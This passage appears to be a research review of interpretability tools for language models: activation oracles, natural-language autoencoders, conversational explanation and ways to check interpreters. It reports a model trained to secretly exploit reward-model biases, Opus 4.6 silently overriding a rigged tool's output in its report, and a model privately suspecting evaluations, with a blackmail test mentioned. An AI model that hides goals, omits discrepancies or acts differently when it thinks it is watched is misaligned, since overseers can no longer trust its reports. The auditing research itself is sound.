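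*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the scoring explains some of the poor results. On a similar test for answers that please the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But it leaned more towards "Yes" when "Yes" was correct, and ranking the cases by how strongly it leaned towards "Yes" gave a score of 0.83.

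Bauer's team also made better training questions. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on a new set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 means guessing. Its answers became more specific, but it still often invented details. Oracles that the team trained further on particular tasks consistently failed to beat linear probes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a later recipe, in which a 27-billion-parameter oracle receives activations from every layer of the model it reads.

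A probe is usually the better choice if a developer already knows what to look for and has labelled examples. An oracle is more useful for open questions, such as why a model changed its answer.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Someone who uses an oracle still has to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement in what is probably the most capable system of this kind so far. They trained two language models together at Anthropic. The verbaliser receives an activation vector and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for a small error, and the team reports their success as

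share explained = 1 − average squared error / average squared distance from the mean

A pair that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, the descriptions don't need anyone to label them.

The score does not require the description to be readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into garbled text even as the score improved. The team therefore first trained both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4, which joint training then raised to 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in their ordinary meaning.

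The descriptions helped Anthropic examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and in one case it replied in Russian to someone who had mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. This led the team to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. Probably nobody would have thought to ask an oracle about this in advance.

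In a harder test, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. Its developers had first trained it on documents about an invented research paper, which claimed that the models used to score chatbots share 52 biases. They had then trained it to exploit most of these biases secretly. Agents that could talk to the model and read the verbaliser's descriptions were able to find this cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, however, they often found the invented paper almost immediately, and the verbaliser added nothing.

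Length is again a problem with these descriptions. Each one covers the activations at a single token and can run to about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript could take five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that AI agents could search and summarise the descriptions. A person would then read one model's summary of another model's description of a third model's activations, and either of the first two models could introduce mistakes.

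### Learning from a model in conversation

A person can also question the model directly. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should actively help its user understand it over many turns of conversation. The model learns what the user knows and adapts its explanations accordingly, and the user gradually comes to understand the model better.

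Suppose a model recommends an unusual chess move. It could ask whether the user sees the threat on the other side of the board. If she does, it can skip that part and explain why the obvious defence fails. If she doesn't, it can show her a simpler position first. She may have just as much to learn, but she has to keep less of it in mind at once.

This approach depends on a cooperative model, and Kim and colleagues concede that it may sacrifice completeness for interaction, which makes it less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. Even a model that isn't trying to deceive can leave out something important. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples, Opus 4.6 used a calculator tool that the team had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. An attribution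 graph indicated that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and relied more on its own result. A user who read only the conversation would not have known to ask about the discrepancy.

A model that explains well may also be good at sounding right. Meske and colleagues propose explanations that adapt to a professional's knowledge and allow follow-up questions. Where appropriate, they would prioritize plausibility in context over full algorithmic detail, which makes it harder to keep the explanation faithful to the system. Their interface mock-ups illustrate the idea but don't show whether using such a system improves decisions.

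Conversational explanations are hard to test because, as Kim and colleagues point out, the person's responses are part of the method. Two users who ask different questions receive different explanations, so researchers can't evaluate one fixed text. They could still randomly assign some people to question the model and others to read a written explanation of the same decision. Both groups would then predict what the model will do in new cases. If the first group did better in the same amount of time, the conversation would have helped, whatever each person had asked. The cases should include some where the model's usual explanation is wrong, because a persuasive conversation could make people do worse on those.

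### Words for concepts that people lack

Conversation works only if both sides have words for what they need to discuss. Gurnee and colleagues' lens, for example, had no single word for "prompt injection". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that this problem is general. They start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. If so, a description in existing words will often miss what a machine has learned, and people will struggle to tell a machine exactly what they mean. They conclude that people should coin new words for the machine concepts they want to learn and the human concepts they want to teach machines.

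A good new word has to be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact pattern of activations on one prompt would be precise, but nobody would need it again. People could use a word that means "something important" almost everywhere, but they would learn very little from it.

A simple way to teach a language model a new word is to add a token to its vocabulary. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and training adjusts only the new token's numbers until prompts that contain it produce the intended behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate one new word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied.

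People use these two words to communicate human concepts to the machine. Their use shows that people can control a model with a new word, but not that people can learn an unfamiliar machine concept from one. New words also burden the reader, as the named concepts did in Lage and colleagues' experiments.

Chess offers better evidence that people can learn concepts from a machine. AlphaZero taught itself chess without studying human games, so it may have found ideas that people have not. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract such concepts and chose chess positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters then studied the concepts, and all four got better at solving these positions.

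In this case, examples replaced the usual definition. A grandmaster can learn to recognise a pattern by studying positions, even if nobody can put it into words. The result supports the view that some machine knowledge is only unfamiliar to people, not beyond their understanding. But four people is a very small sample, and these four were among the best players in the world. Solving positions chosen to illustrate a concept is also easier than recognising whether it applies in an ordinary game.

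### How can a reader check the interpreter?

Grandmasters can test a chess idea by playing it out, but someone who reads that a model "suspects a trick" has no such test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbaliser made false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training, though it was usually right about the general theme. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it correctly named the subject but wrongly claimed that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle.

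One check is to ask the same question several times and keep only the answers that recur. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues sampled an oracle ten times for each question and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the questions still had an answer. Out of 1,000 questions, about 194 would have an answer, and about 11 of those answers would be wrong. The verbaliser's claims are also more reliable if they recur at several neighbouring tokens.

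Agreement between an interpreter's answers can't reveal an error it makes every time. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what number a model was about to give as its answer, the oracle kept returning "10" and "12", even when the right answer was 138 or −8369. Asking the interpreter how sure it is may not help either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that an oracle's stated confidence can carry almost no information about whether its answer is correct.

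The reconstructor can also help check claims. If a claim reflects something in the activations, deleting it from the description should make the rebuilt vector less accurate. On average, deleting true claims reduced accuracy more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to use for judging individual claims.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, explains why this might happen. Training tests whether a description is good enough to rebuild one activation vector, but not whether it rules out a similar description that is false. In his tests on one publicly released model, the reconstructor preferred the true description to descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the true description in only one claim, the reconstructor preferred the true one 60.2% of the time. That preference could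 easily be chance, since there were 35 cases and the standard error was 6.7 percentage points. A high reconstruction score can therefore show that a description belongs to the right activations without showing that its details are right. Denamganaï suggests adding comparisons with false alternatives to the training.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. While Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the verbaliser's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme it with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines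 were odd. The experiment shows that something in the description was connected to the model's choice, but it doesn't confirm the description's other claims.

Researchers can also change a situation in a way that should change the model's beliefs, and see whether the descriptions change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for descriptions of Opus 4.6 suspecting it was in a test. They read the descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any mentioned a test. They counted 4% of transcripts from real coding work, and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the share. This is good evidence that the descriptions track something real, although the percentages don't show how strongly the model suspected a test.

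None of these checks fully separates what the activations contain from what the interpreter has already learned. Li and colleagues found that when an interpreter had learned facts that the other model hadn't, it made up answers from its own knowledge. In the chocolate experiment, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model being investigated, so it had also learned about the invented paper. It could have mentioned the paper from memory even if the investigated model wasn't using that knowledge at the time. The mention would still help an auditor, because the information came from the investigated model's own training, but it would be weaker evidence about why that model wrote a particular reply.

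Using a copy can also hide a fault. In a LessWrong post about training oracles without a safe base model, oracles that started from models with an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour, even though the verbaliser in the chocolate experiment succeeded from a similar starting point. An auditor may not be able to avoid this by using an earlier version of the model, because some behaviours develop gradually or appear during the first stage of training.

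Checking what an interpreter reports also can't reveal what it leaves out. In an evaluation that gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's written responses mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the interpreter's descriptions did. The descriptions came from 50 sampled tokens, which had probably missed the relevant part of a long response, and even descriptions at neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that other methods might detect a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, even if the verbaliser could not describe it. As with the simplified explanations of the loan network, a report that shows no problem is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.
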